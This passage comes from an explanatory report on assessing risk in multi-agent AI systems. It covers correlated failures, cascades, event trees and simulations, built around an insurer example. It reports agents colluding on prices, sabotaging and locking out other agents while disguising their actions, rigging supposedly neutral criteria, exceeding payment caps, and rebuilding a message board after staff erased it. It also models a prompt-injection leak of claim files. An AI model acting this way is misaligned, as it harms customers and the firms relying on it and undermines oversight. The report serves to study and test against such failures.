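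The method's predictions of how strongly a whole system would respond to an error had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with measurements, compared with 0.47 for a regression that left out the individual agents. Yu and colleagues also used the method to choose which agent should receive extra evidence from a document search. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no search, with 16% more text to process. They tested only Qwen models, on questions with known answers, and their scores are not probabilities of failure. The insurer's staff could use the method to decide which agent to strengthen first, but not to estimate how many customers would get the wrong credit.

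### When agents fail together

If agents share a model, the average size of a cascade can be misleading, because the agents may accept the same errors. Suppose an agent passes an error to three others, and each has a 20% chance of accepting it. The average number of further failures is 0.6 whether or not they decide independently. But the chance that all three accept the error is 0.8% if they decide independently and 20% if they always decide alike.

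A similar problem limits what a firm can gain by averaging. Suppose *N* agents each estimate the cost of a repair and the firm uses their average. Each agent's error has variance σ², and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Taking an average divides the sum by *N*, which divides its variance by *N*²:

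variance of the average = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²]/*N*² = σ²[1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)ρ]

This equals ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*N*. Adding agents shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so the variance never falls below ρσ². If ρ is 0.5, the average of three agents has 67% of the variance of a single agent, the average of ten has 55%, and the average of a thousand still has just over 50%. The firm's average can never have lower variance than the average of 1/ρ independent agents, which is two here.

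For yes-or-no decisions, assessors need the probability that every safeguard misses the same thing. Suppose three reviewers check each claim, a false claim is accepted only if all three miss it, and each misses 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, all three miss 0.1% of false claims (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose the reviewers run on one model, and a blind spot in that model causes half of each reviewer's misses. The blind spot lets 5% of false claims past all three. Each reviewer also independently misses about 5.3% of the remaining false claims, but all three miss the same claim only about 0.01% of the time. In total, about 5% of false claims get past all three, which is 50 times the figure for independent reviewers.

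| Share of misses due to the blind spot | False claims that all three miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 50% | 50 |
| All | 100 |

A single reviewer would miss 100 of every 1,000 false claims. Because half of those misses would come from the shared blind spot, adding a second and third reviewer would only halve the number, and a fourth would make almost no difference. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The cause could also be an instruction that all the reviewers follow or an incomplete claim file that they all read. Staff can test for this by planting 1,000 false claims and counting how many get past all three reviewers. If the number is much higher than expected from the reviewers' separate miss rates, the misses have a common cause.

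### A simulation of AI-managed wealth

Using models from several suppliers reduces this problem less than one might hope, because different companies' models often agree. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) examines what this could mean for a stock market in which AI agents manage many people's savings.

In Kohli's simulation, every client has an agent that forms views on the market, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. They trade 20 large American stocks and can also hold cash. The underlying price movements come from 8,312 days of real returns between 1990 and 2022. The agents' trades also move prices, in proportion to the square root of the orders the market has not yet absorbed. Half the agents reduce their holdings when prices become volatile, and 30% of agents halve their holdings when their client's portfolio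 has fallen more than 15% from its peak.

Kohli took the suppliers' market shares from chatbot usage in September 2026, when the largest had 80.5%. Earlier research suggested that about half the variation in a model's views is common to all suppliers. Kohli also assumed that 40% of the variation in agents' views comes from clients' personal circumstances. The average correlation between two agents' views is then about 0.49, so even millions of agents count as only about two independent investors. Spreading the clients evenly over many suppliers would raise that number to 3.5.

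The main measure of risk is the five-day market fall caused by the agents themselves that only the worst 1% of periods exceed. It was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5%, and 2.16% at 15%. Depending on the agents' market share, this was 1.47 to 1.90 times the figure for conventional automated advisers, which had the same views but reviewed each client only about once a month.

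However, the fall did not get worse when the agents relied on fewer suppliers. Dividing clients equally among ten suppliers changed it by only 0.2%, well within the margin of error. Kohli's explanation is that an agent's views mostly lead it to sell one stock and buy another. If many agents share those views, they crowd into the same stocks but take little money out of the market as a whole. The whole market falls when their risk rules make them all sell at once. Varying the settings of those rules, spreading trades over five days and limiting the agents' daily trading during a rush reduced the fall by 63%.

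The evidence on crowding is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Using ten equal suppliers reduced distortions in relative stock prices by only 1%, or 5% if agents acted more strongly on their views. Making the agents' views more personal reduced the distortions by 10% and 15% respectively. The results support the claim that similar views cause crowding, but give little reason to think adding suppliers would prevent it.

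Concentration mattered much more when one supplier made a mistake. Five days of misleading views from the largest supplier pushed the market down by as much as 1.05%, compared with 0.19% for one of ten equal suppliers. When the same mistake affected every supplier, the market fell by a little over 1.2% no matter how Kohli divided the clients.

Kohli's theory also includes a kind of cascade, in which falling prices lead agents to sell, which pushes prices down further. If each fall causes another that is κ times as large, the total is 1/(1 − κ) times the original, as in the formula for cascades. But this amplification hardly mattered in the simulation, partly because each additional sale moved prices less than the one before. An index that Kohli designed to predict the agents' effect worked equally well without κ. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from agents reacting to the same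 signal, and much less from their reactions to each other.

The exact figures are less reliable than the mechanism. Nobody knows what share of the market agents will manage, and the simulation doesn't explicitly include investors who might buy when the agents sell. Kohli tested the index only on simulated economies. The effect also depends on the kind of crisis. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points, but in a replay of 2008 they made it 1.5 points shallower because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

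Nagaraj and Lee concluded that firms can't diversify away the risk of a shared model. Kohli found that a shared rule can be a bigger problem than a shared model. If the insurer gave each reviewer a different model but told them all to approve any claim the file didn't contradict, a false claim with nothing in the file against it would still get past all three.

### Why dense connections can help or harm

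In the formula for cascades, more links always make a failure spread further. Bank regulators have found the question harder, because a bank in trouble can also get support from the banks it is connected to. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that whether more links help or hurt depends on the size of the shock.

In their model, *n* banks of equal size owe money to each other and to outside creditors, such as depositors, who get paid first. In a normal year, each bank has some money left after paying the outsiders. One bank then suffers a loss. Suppose the loss is smaller than the banks' combined spare money, and the banks owe each other enough for trouble to spread. The safest network is then one in which every bank owes every other bank equally, because the loss divides into small pieces that the others can absorb.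 The most fragile is a ring, in which each bank owes all its interbank debt to a single neighbour.

Once the loss exceeds the banks' total spare money, the fully connected network becomes as fragile as the ring, and every bank fails. Networks made up of weakly connected groups do better, because the failing group's outside creditors bear part of the loss and the other groups escape it.

For example, take ten banks with £1 million to spare each, and compare a fully connected network with two separate groups of five:

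| Loss at one bank | Failures if all ten are connected | Failures with two groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| £8 million | 1 | 5 |
| £12 million | 10 | 5 |

Separating the groups increases the damage from the smaller loss and reduces the damage from the larger one, so choosing the safer design requires a rough estimate of how large the losses will be. The number of simultaneous losses also matters, because if two banks suffer losses at the same time, the threshold for each loss falls from £10 million to £5 million. A correlated failure can therefore push a well-connected system over the threshold even if it could have absorbed each loss alone.

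*Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey, describes financial networks as robust yet fragile. *Network Sensitivity of Systemic Risk* (2018) cites findings that no single layout is always safest and that correlated shocks change the effect of network density.

The theory applies only partly to AI agents. When more creditors share a bank's loss, each loses less, but an error doesn't shrink when more agents read it. If the records agent writes a false note and ten agents read it, each gets the whole error. The formula for cascades fits that case better. The bank model fits better when agents share work. If one of ten records agents stops, the other nine can take over its requests, but they may all fall behind if the backlog is too large. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that a network's role depends on what passes along its links. An assessor should therefore ask whether connected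 agents would share a problem or each receive all of it.

### Multiplying the steps

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines estimates for the individual steps of an accident into a figure for the whole. Engineers developed it for spacecraft and nuclear power stations. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) extends it to general-purpose AI systems. Two of PRA's main tools are the event tree, which starts with a cause and traces its possible consequences, and the fault tree, which starts with the harm and works back to its causes.

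Suppose the insurer adds a check on outgoing emails, and its staff want to know how likely an attacker is to steal the claim files this year. The attacker would have to send an email with a hidden instruction, the intake agent would have to obey it, and the check would have to miss the reply. With invented probabilities, the event tree looks like this:

| Attack this year? | Agent obeys? | Check misses it? | Probability | Result |
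|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (0.5) | – | – | 0.5 | Nothing happens |
| Yes (0.5) | No (0.9) | – | 0.45 | The agent ignores the instruction |
| Yes (0.5) | Yes (0.1) | No (0.9) | 0.045 | The check stops the email |
| Yes (0.5) | Yes (0.1) | Yes (0.1) | 0.005 | The files leak |

The chance of a leak is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. That matches the insurer's original figures, so the expected loss is again £30,000 a year.

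Each probability has to take the earlier steps into account. The last 0.1 is the chance that the check misses an email when the instruction has already fooled the intake agent. If the check runs on the same model as the intake agent, the same wording may fool it too. Testing the check only on ordinary emails would give the wrong probability. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the leak five times as likely and increases the expected loss to £150,000.

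Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose a band of likelihood instead of an exact probability. The nine bands run from about one in ten or more to less than one in a trillion. Assessors also choose one of six levels of severity, and they record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. When team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest remaining estimate.

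The summary report gives the highest risk level among the scenarios for each part of the system. This keeps the worst scenario visible but can hide the combined risk of smaller ones. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1-in-200 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is almost 1 in 20, but the highest level would be the same as for a single scenario. A separate table in the workbook counts the scenarios at each level, so assessors should read the two together.

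### Whether guessed numbers help

Supporters of PRA argue that people make decisions about risk anyway, and that using numbers at least makes their assumptions visible. Two managers who disagree about whether a leak is "unlikely" may never find out why. They might discover from an event tree that they agree about the attacker and disagree only about the check, which they can test. Wisakanto and colleagues also point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers have long used PRA for rare accidents with little historical data.

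But those engineers can usually divide a system into parts whose failure rates they know or can model. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that this works badly for AI, because a model doesn't divide neatly into parts and its behaviour can change with further training or a new release. They compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. An AI system may also fail in a way that isn't on the tree. An event tree for OpenAI's tests in July 2026 could have included the known route to the internet, but it might have missed the agents setting up another message board after staff erased the first.

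Multiplying the probabilities also compounds their uncertainty. Suppose the insurer's staff think the chance of an attack is between 0.2 and 1, and the other two probabilities are each between 0.03 and 0.3. The chance of a leak could then be anywhere from about 1 in 5,600 to 1 in 11, a 500-fold range, so reporting it as "1 in 200" would give a false impression of precision. The tree also doesn't account for repeated attempts. One attempt has a 1% chance of getting past both the agent and the check, but the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 39%.

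The critics are right about the total, but comparisons between options can be much more reliable. Suppose a check that runs on a different model misses 10% of the dangerous emails, and one that runs on the same model misses 50%. A leak is then a fifth as likely with the first check as with the second, whatever the chance of an attack. The staff can measure both miss rates with planted emails, although attackers may later learn to write messages that get past the better check. The staff would have good reason to pay for the better check even though they couldn't tell whether the remaining risk was nearer 1 in 5,600 or 1 in 11.

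## Simulating groups of agents

The insurer's staff can use planted emails to measure how often a check misses a dangerous message. But each agent's next step depends on what the others have already written. To learn what the agents will do to each other over a month of ordinary work, the staff have to run them together in an artificial environment, where the claim files are invented and a wrong credit loses no real money. Reid and colleagues call simulation the "workhorse" of testing before deployment.

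### What to build, vary and record

A simulation has four parts, and the staff can change any of them between runs.

| Part | At the insurer | What the staff could vary |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Invented customers, claim files and a test payment system | The number of complaints and the share that are false |
| Agents | The three agents, with their model, instructions, tools and memory | The number of agents, the tools, the model version |
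| Communication | Messages and the notes folder | Who can read the folder, and whether messages arrive late or not at all |
| Safeguards | The £50 limit and the manager's off switch | Whether a safeguard works, fails or is missing |

The environment has to respond to what the agents do. If the payments agent issues a credit, the customer's balance has to change. Ordinary software can update the balance, and another language model can play the customer.

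The agents need exactly the configuration they will have at work. Reid and colleagues warn that anyone who rewords an agent's instructions or adds a tool is in effect testing a different agent. They suggest deliberately rewording the instructions, without changing the meaning, to see whether the group behaves differently. If a trivial rewording leads to a leak in a simulated month that was safe under the original wording, the staff can't rely on the earlier result.

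Injecting faults is useful because an ordinary run may never produce them. The staff could cut off the file search halfway through a case, or replace the records agent with one that returns the wrong file. They also need to repeat each run from the same starting point, since language models can respond differently to the same input.

The staff should record every tool call, message and note, the state of the environment after each step, and whether the customer's problem was solved. They can also keep the agents' written reasoning, but it may not reflect what produced an action, so the payment ledger is better evidence than an agent's account of why it paid. If another language model reads the transcripts, people should check a sample of its verdicts, and check again after any meaningful change to the agents. It also helps to give the whole task to a single agent, because if that agent makes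 the same mistake, the interaction between agents may not be the cause.

### Simple rules or real models

Agents in a simulation can follow fixed rules instead of using a language model, as Kohli's investors did. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) argues that fixed rules let researchers interpret every mechanism and remove any parameter to see what it did, while language models still behave inconsistently in social simulations. But according to *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), simple rules often fail to reproduce the complex dynamics of real groups.

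One way to get some of both advantages is to measure a language model's behaviour and build rule-based agents from the measurements. Baumann and Starnini (2026) did this with mistral:7b, a small open model, in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They told the model how many accounts it followed and how many of those had shared a post, then asked whether it would share the post. They repeated each question 200 times to estimate its probability of sharing. They then compared networks of 1,000 simple agents that shared posts with those probabilities to networks of 1,000 language-model agents. The two matched closely, including the points at which a post suddenly spread to most of the network.

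An agent in these networks decides again whether to share a post each time another of its contacts shares it, so its chances of sharing accumulate, as they do for an agent that rereads a false note. If the chances are 10%, 20% and 30% at three successive decisions, the chance that it has shared the post by the end is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

The prediction worked only when the researchers had measured the model with the right number of contacts. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent had at most a 1% chance of sharing it too. When 20 of 100 had shared it, which is the same fraction, the chance was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. The same could be true of the insurer's agents. If the staff measure how often the payments agent believes a note that half of its fellow agents have confirmed, they can't assume that the rate will stay the same after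 the firm adds ten more agents.

These agents were also unusually easy to imitate because they had no memory and saw only a post and two numbers. The measurements therefore covered everything they could react to. Nobody could compile such a complete table of responses for an agent that reads emails, notes and claim files.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, found a case where simple agents gave the wrong answer. Groups of 40 agents searched for a hidden combination of settings. Each wrong idea led to new wrong ideas in the next round unless a test result ruled it out, and agents could learn of results from others they had links to. In a simplified form of the theory, the number of wrong ideas changes each round by a factor of

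*b*(1 − *q*)^*d*

where *b* is the number of new ideas each one produces, *q* is the chance that one agent's report rules out a given wrong idea, and *d* is the number of agents that report. If *b* is 2 and *q* is 0.1, the factor is 1.06 with six links and 0.96 with seven. The seventh link therefore turns steady growth in wrong ideas into steady decline.

Rule-based agents needed roughly as many links as the theory predicted. Language-model agents often needed more, especially if they could choose what to report. On a task based on aircraft collision-avoidance software, the theory predicted about 11 links. Groups using the model Qwen3.5-9B needed 13 when software passed on every result automatically, and 29 when the agents decided which results to report. They often didn't report failed tests, which the others needed to rule out wrong ideas.

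Zheng and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of GPT-6 luna didn't help either. The number of links needed usually rose or stayed about the same. The agents converged on the same promising ideas, and on the aircraft task the average number of different settings they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3. Yet each agent was at least as likely as before to solve the task, so an upgrade can improve every member of a group and still reduce what they gain from working together.

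Rule-based agents are useful for comparing hundreds of designs and finding where problems might start, but approval should be based on runs with the real models.

### Anthropic's groups of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several such runs with Claude models. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all had the same instructions and access to a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid.

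With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. The group therefore found about three times as many flaws per token. But roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories that the independent agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The group's main advantage seems to have been its freedom to look where flaws were easiest to find, although its agents also built their own tools and specialised. The comparison would have been fairer if the independent agents had had the same freedom.

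Finding flaws is easy to divide among agents, because one agent's mistake doesn't ruin another's work. Writing a program together is harder. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The games were all bad, and it made little difference whether the agents organised themselves, had assigned roles or reported to a chief executive agent. But the way agents worked together differed greatly between model generations.

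With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that entered the common code fell steeply as the groups grew. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed their changes. An assessor who counted only completed changes would have rated all three newer models well and missed that the agents in two of the three cases had mostly stopped collaborating.

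### Copies that act alike

Copies of one model in the same situation tend to do the same thing. When 30 agents started a game project at the same moment, 18 created code branches with the same name. This was harmless, but the same behavior can exhaust a shared service. In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They began sending requests up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. A single run shows how bad the congestion can get, but not how often it happens.

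A test of one agent would be unlikely to reveal this, because a lone agent that asks 30 times a second may just finish its job faster. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing the system, but whether they would use it depends on their instructions and on the model.

Agents that act alike can also stop competing with each other. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market where each sold the same goods, paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still used the public price list to match each other's prices to the penny. A dependency map of this market would therefore have to include the price list as well as any direct channels between agents.

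### Trusting too much and too little

Agents in a group also have to judge what other agents tell them. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as choosing a route, based on reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could notice contradictions and work out which source to ignore. Newer models were generally better at this. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

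In another test, which required the opposite skill, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, but some agents also had private facts that favoured the better one. To choose well, the agents had to share their private facts and take each other's seriously. In 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

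The insurer's agents would need both skills. The payments agent should doubt a note that contradicts the claim file, but it should also take into account the records agent's report that the customer was paid last week, even if no other agent has seen this. A general instruction to be more sceptical might help the payments agent reject false notes but also make it dismiss correct information that only one agent has.

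### Three agents with conflicting instructions

In one experiment, Anthropic reproduced an ordinary mistake in assigning work by telling three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies initially knew about the others. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

Agents of every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, locked each other out of the computer and disguised what they were doing. An episode could end by force, with all but one agent giving up, with a truce, or not at all. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, often after the agents had worked out that they simply had conflicting instructions.

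That is a large improvement, but a count of truces makes the newer models' conduct look better than it was. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before reaching an agreement. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by testing which language ran fastest. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers then gave up the tasks their users had set, so two of the three users would not have got what they asked for.

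Anthropic concludes that greater ability doesn't automatically make an agent treat other agents well. A more capable agent may understand a conflict better, but it can also win one by force more quickly. The experiments can't separate the effects of ability and training, since each model differs in both. They also used only Claude models, mostly in identical circumstances, and Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike. The results still give a firm whose supplier is about to replace the model a good reason to test separately whether the group completes its work and how its members treat each other while doing it.

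### EAIR's definition of a failure

A run can end with the task complete and a rule broken, so assessors need a way to decide what counts as a failure of interaction. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally using a pair, (*o*, φ), in which *o* is something the agents do, such as paying compensation, and φ is a property that has to survive it, such as a limit on the total. Given the record of a run, τ, and the policies, permissions and facts that applied, *K*, φ(τ, *K*) is 1 if the property still holds and 0 if it doesn't. If the record isn't good enough to decide, the run stays unassessed.

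A broken rule alone doesn't make an interaction failure. The assessor also has to meet four criteria:

- identify the boundary where agents or their work met, such as a handoff or a shared account
- show that this boundary caused the violation, made it worse, authorised it or let it through a check
- show that the property no longer held at the point that mattered
- cite the steps in the record that prove all this

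If one agent invents a figure and another passes it on unchanged, with its source and all its caveats, the second criterion isn't met, because the fault is the first agent's. The error becomes an interaction failure if, for example, the second agent records the figure as verified and someone relies on it.

### Five small workplaces

The researchers built five simulated workplaces, each designed to make one kind of failure possible. They ran each workplace with ten models from a common list, apart from a few substitutions.

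| Workplace | Failure | Runs in which it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Permitted payments add up to more than the shared cap | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| Incident review | The official report repeats a powerful manager's false claim | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| Sales | An email to a customer misstates whether a discount has approval or is awaiting it | 38 of 150 (25%) |
| Staff enquiries | Restricted details reach an employee who may not see them | 70 of 90 (78%) |
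| Contract review | The contract goes to a reviewer without access to the relevant policy | 149 of 240 (62%) |

The customer-service workplace is the most similar to the insurer. Five agents deal, one after another, with the same customer, who wants compensation and doesn't mention earlier payments. Each agent may pay up to $20 without approval, and can pay the customer only once. The company's handbook limits the total to $40 per customer per quarter, but no software enforces this. Looking up earlier payments takes up much of the time an agent has for the case, while a generous payment improves the rating the customer gives.

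In one run, the first three payments were $15, $20 and $5, which reached the $40 cap. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10. The next agent read $50 and paid $15, bringing the total to $65, although every payment was within the individual limit.

Agents exceeded the cap in 48 runs, including one in which a payment also broke the individual limit. In about two-thirds of these, the agent that crossed the cap already had the previous total, so lack of information was usually not the problem. But agents had searched for the policy in only an eighth of these runs, and the agent mentioned the cap in just one. Pressure made the failure more common but was not its only cause. The failure occurred in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 when managers sent warnings and the instructions stressed performance.

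The other workplaces have some of the same features. In the staff enquiries, a specialist agent could ask who the employee was and what they were allowed to see, but none did in any of the 90 runs. In the incident reviews, reviewers investigated a false claim less when it came from a vice-president with power over their staffing and performance ratings than when it came from an intern. The intern's claim got into the official report in only 1.7% of runs.

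No model was safest on every test, so a firm that chooses a model based on one test could miss its failures on another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, disclosed restricted details in only one of nine runs, the best result of the ten models, but sent 21 of 24 contracts to the wrong reviewer.

Ma and colleagues designed the workplaces to be vulnerable, so these percentages don't estimate how often the failures happen in real companies. They are more useful for showing where a failure starts and where something stops it. In the sales workplace, signs of a misstated approval appeared in 96 runs, but the agents caught 60 of them before the customer received anything. They caught 35 of those at a single step, where the sales agent decides whether to send the email. If the firm later removed that step to save time, many more errors would probably get through, even if the other agents stayed the same.

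### Finding a failure and repairing it

EAIR also includes a four-stage repair procedure. An auditor agent reads the record of a run without knowing which failure the workplace was built to produce. It reports what went wrong, cites the relevant steps and says what a repair has to achieve. A second agent changes the workplace, and a third reviews the change and sends it back if it is inadequate. The researchers then run the repaired version with new cases and audit it again.

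The rules prevent some obvious forms of cheating. The repair agent can't swap the models, remove agents, rewrite the task or alter the scoring. A repair must also keep at least 95% of the useful work, so that an agent can't enforce the cap by refusing every customer.

In a test on 100 records, the auditor detected a problem in all 44 that contained the failure under study. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56, and at least some of these were real. In one run, the total stayed under the cap, but an agent told the customer about concessions that nobody had applied to the account.

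In the repaired customer service workplace, the payment software adds up everything the customer has received that quarter, from any agent, before it releases more money. In 20 new runs, no total went over $40. Across all five workplaces, the original failures occurred in 3 of 100 new runs, all three in sales.

However, the auditor found other problems in nine of the 20 repaired customer-service runs. In the most common kind, the finance agent rejected a customer's request, and a different agent then paid it under its own authority. The new check allowed the payment despite the rejection because the total was still below the cap.

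The retest has weaknesses too. It used only GPT-5.6 Sol, which had broken the cap in two of six earlier runs. The same model also played the customer and served as the auditor, so it could have missed problems in its own behaviour. This doesn't affect the payment totals, which come straight from the ledger. But for customer service, the results report compliance with the cap and not how much useful work was done, so it is unclear how many customers with good claims still got their money.

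### More payments agents at the insurer

Suppose the insurer's business grows, and the staff replace the single payments agent with separate agents for repairs, billing, complaints and so on. Each can credit a customer up to £50 once a quarter. The handbook limits each customer's total credits to £100 a quarter, but nothing enforces this.

A rule-based simulation of this system is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a persistent customer approaches every agent, and each agent independently pays the full £50 with probability 0.6 and otherwise pays nothing. The total exceeds £100 only if at least three agents pay.

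| Payments agents | Most the customer can get | Chance of exceeding £100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50 | 0% |
| 2 | £100 | 0% |
| 3 | £150 | 22% |
| 4 | £200 | 48% |
| 5 | £250 | 68% |

The failure first becomes possible when the third agent is added, even though that agent is identical to the other two and would pass the same tests. Adding the second agent changes nothing, so the staff might reasonably expect the third to be harmless as well.

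The table assumes that the agents decide independently, but agents that share a model may not. If three agents always make the same decision, the chance of exceeding the cap is 60%. To find out which figure is more accurate, the staff would have to run the real agents with a simulated customer who conceals the earlier credits. Real agents might also pay less when they see the ledger, though most of the agents in EAIR's customer-service runs did not reduce their payments enough.

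Checking the customer's total in the payment system would prevent the breach for any number of agents. The staff should then search the simulation's records for rejected requests that another agent later paid, since these won't show up in the totals.

### Growing the system one step at a time

The same approach works for any kind of growth. The staff first run the current system many times to see how much the results vary without any changes. They then add one tool, link or agent and repeat the runs with everything else the same, including the invented customers. If the results shift by more than the ordinary variation, the addition is responsible, either alone or together with something already there. The staff can find out which by removing the older parts one at a time.

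Assessors should look at the individual runs as well as the average. Suppose that after a change, half the runs have no wrong credits and the other half have 100. The average is 50, which matches none of the runs and doesn't show that the system can now produce either result.

Abrupt changes do occur in groups of language models. In the experiments by Baumann and Starnini, three of the four posts spread gradually further through a sparse network as more agents initially shared them. The fourth hardly spread when the share of agents initially sharing it was below about 1.6%, but reached 73% of the network at that level. Only the posts' content differed, so testing the first three would have given no warning of this jump.

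The number of agents can have a similar effect. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that, in a simple coordination game, a group's biases change non-linearly with its size, and that the pattern depends on the model. Interaction can also introduce biases that the individual models don't have. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compares groups of 20 to 500 agents and concludes that larger groups are probably at least as easy to tip into a bad collective opinion as groups of 50. A trial with five agents may therefore not reliably predict how a group of fifty will behave.

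Testing in large steps saves time but can miss the point where behaviour changes. Zheng and colleagues tested groups with 0, 8, 16, 24 and 39 links per agent and estimated the critical number of links by drawing a straight line between the results on either side of it. That was good enough to compare models, but a firm that wanted to know whether one more link was safe would have to test the values in between. It could first find the likely range with rule-based agents, which take little compute, then run the real models only within that range.

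### Why nobody can test every order

A system that grows in steps can reach the same design by different routes. The number of combinations of changes grows as fast as the number of possible groups of agents, and the number of orders soon grows much faster. *n* changes can be made in *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 orders.

| Changes | Orders |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 120 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | About 2.4 billion billion |

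Testing every order of ten changes once would take almost seven years at one minute per order, and the staff need several runs of each order.

The order of changes matters because agents keep notes and memories from one change to the next, so the staff need to test different orders as well as different combinations. The insurer added the email tool before the notes folder, so the folder was empty when a leak first became possible. If the folder had come first, the records agent might have spent months filling it with claim details, and the email tool would then have exposed all of them on its first day. Both orders produce the same final design, but the second puts far more data at risk.

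The staff can avoid most of this problem by simulating only the next step. They already know which changes the firm has made and in what order, so they can copy the current system, including its notes and memories, replace the customers' details with invented ones, and add the newly requested change. If several requests are waiting, the capability closure can help them decide which combinations to run first, starting with those that would supply the last missing ingredient for a forbidden outcome. It is also worth simulating the requested changes in a few random orders, because the closure contains only dangers that somebody has already written down.

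## How far test results hold in real use

Suppose the insurer's staff run their agents through 300 simulated requests and nothing goes wrong. How far they can rely on this result depends on the test's validity, which is how well it measures what they want to measure and how well its results hold outside the test. Reid and colleagues (2025) treat validity as a property of the conclusion as well as the measurement, so the same 300 runs could be good evidence that the agents sort requests correctly but poor evidence that they will keep claim files private.

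### Five kinds of validity

Reid and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity, and a test of the insurer's agents could fail on any of them.

| Kind | Question | How a test at the insurer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Every simulated customer is honest, and every note arrives on time |
| Criterion | Do the results predict real outcomes or agree with a trusted measure? | Agents that close more simulated cases don't settle more real ones correctly |
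| Construct | Does the measurement capture what the staff care about? | Staff count the messages in which agents agree, but the agents agree on the wrong claim file |
| External | Do the results carry over to other settings? | Agents share information in a negotiation game but not in a queue of claims |
| Consequential | What happens if people act on the results and the results are wrong? | A good score persuades the manager to remove the clerk who checks credits |

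Poor construct validity is easy to overlook in a group of agents, because convenient numbers from the logs, such as messages sent, may have little to do with how well the agents work together. Criterion validity is hard to check for a new system, because there are no real outcomes yet to compare with its test results. The insurer could partly address this problem by running the system on last year's claims, since the staff already know which of those customers deserved a credit.

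The staff need more evidence when relying on a flawed test would do more harm, a concern known as consequential validity. The insurer can tolerate a flawed test of small credits much more easily than one that leads the manager to believe wrongly that the claim files are safe.

### What a simulation leaves out

Staff have to simplify a simulation to make it affordable, and each simplification can hide a failure. For example, an agent tested with two tools may choose badly when it has twenty, and an intake agent tested only on neatly completed forms may mishandle a rambling email about two different repairs.

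Results from toy games may also fail to carry over to real use. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but if both do it, both end up worse off than if neither had. An agent that is greedy in this game may not be greedy when it divides a repair budget, because a language model's apparent values can change with the setting.

Short test runs miss anything that develops slowly, such as agents adapting to each other's habits. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes a test in which a Claude model worked on its intended target for about 1,800 actions before it attacked a real company it had mistaken for part of the exercise. A test that ended after 1,000 actions would have missed the attack.

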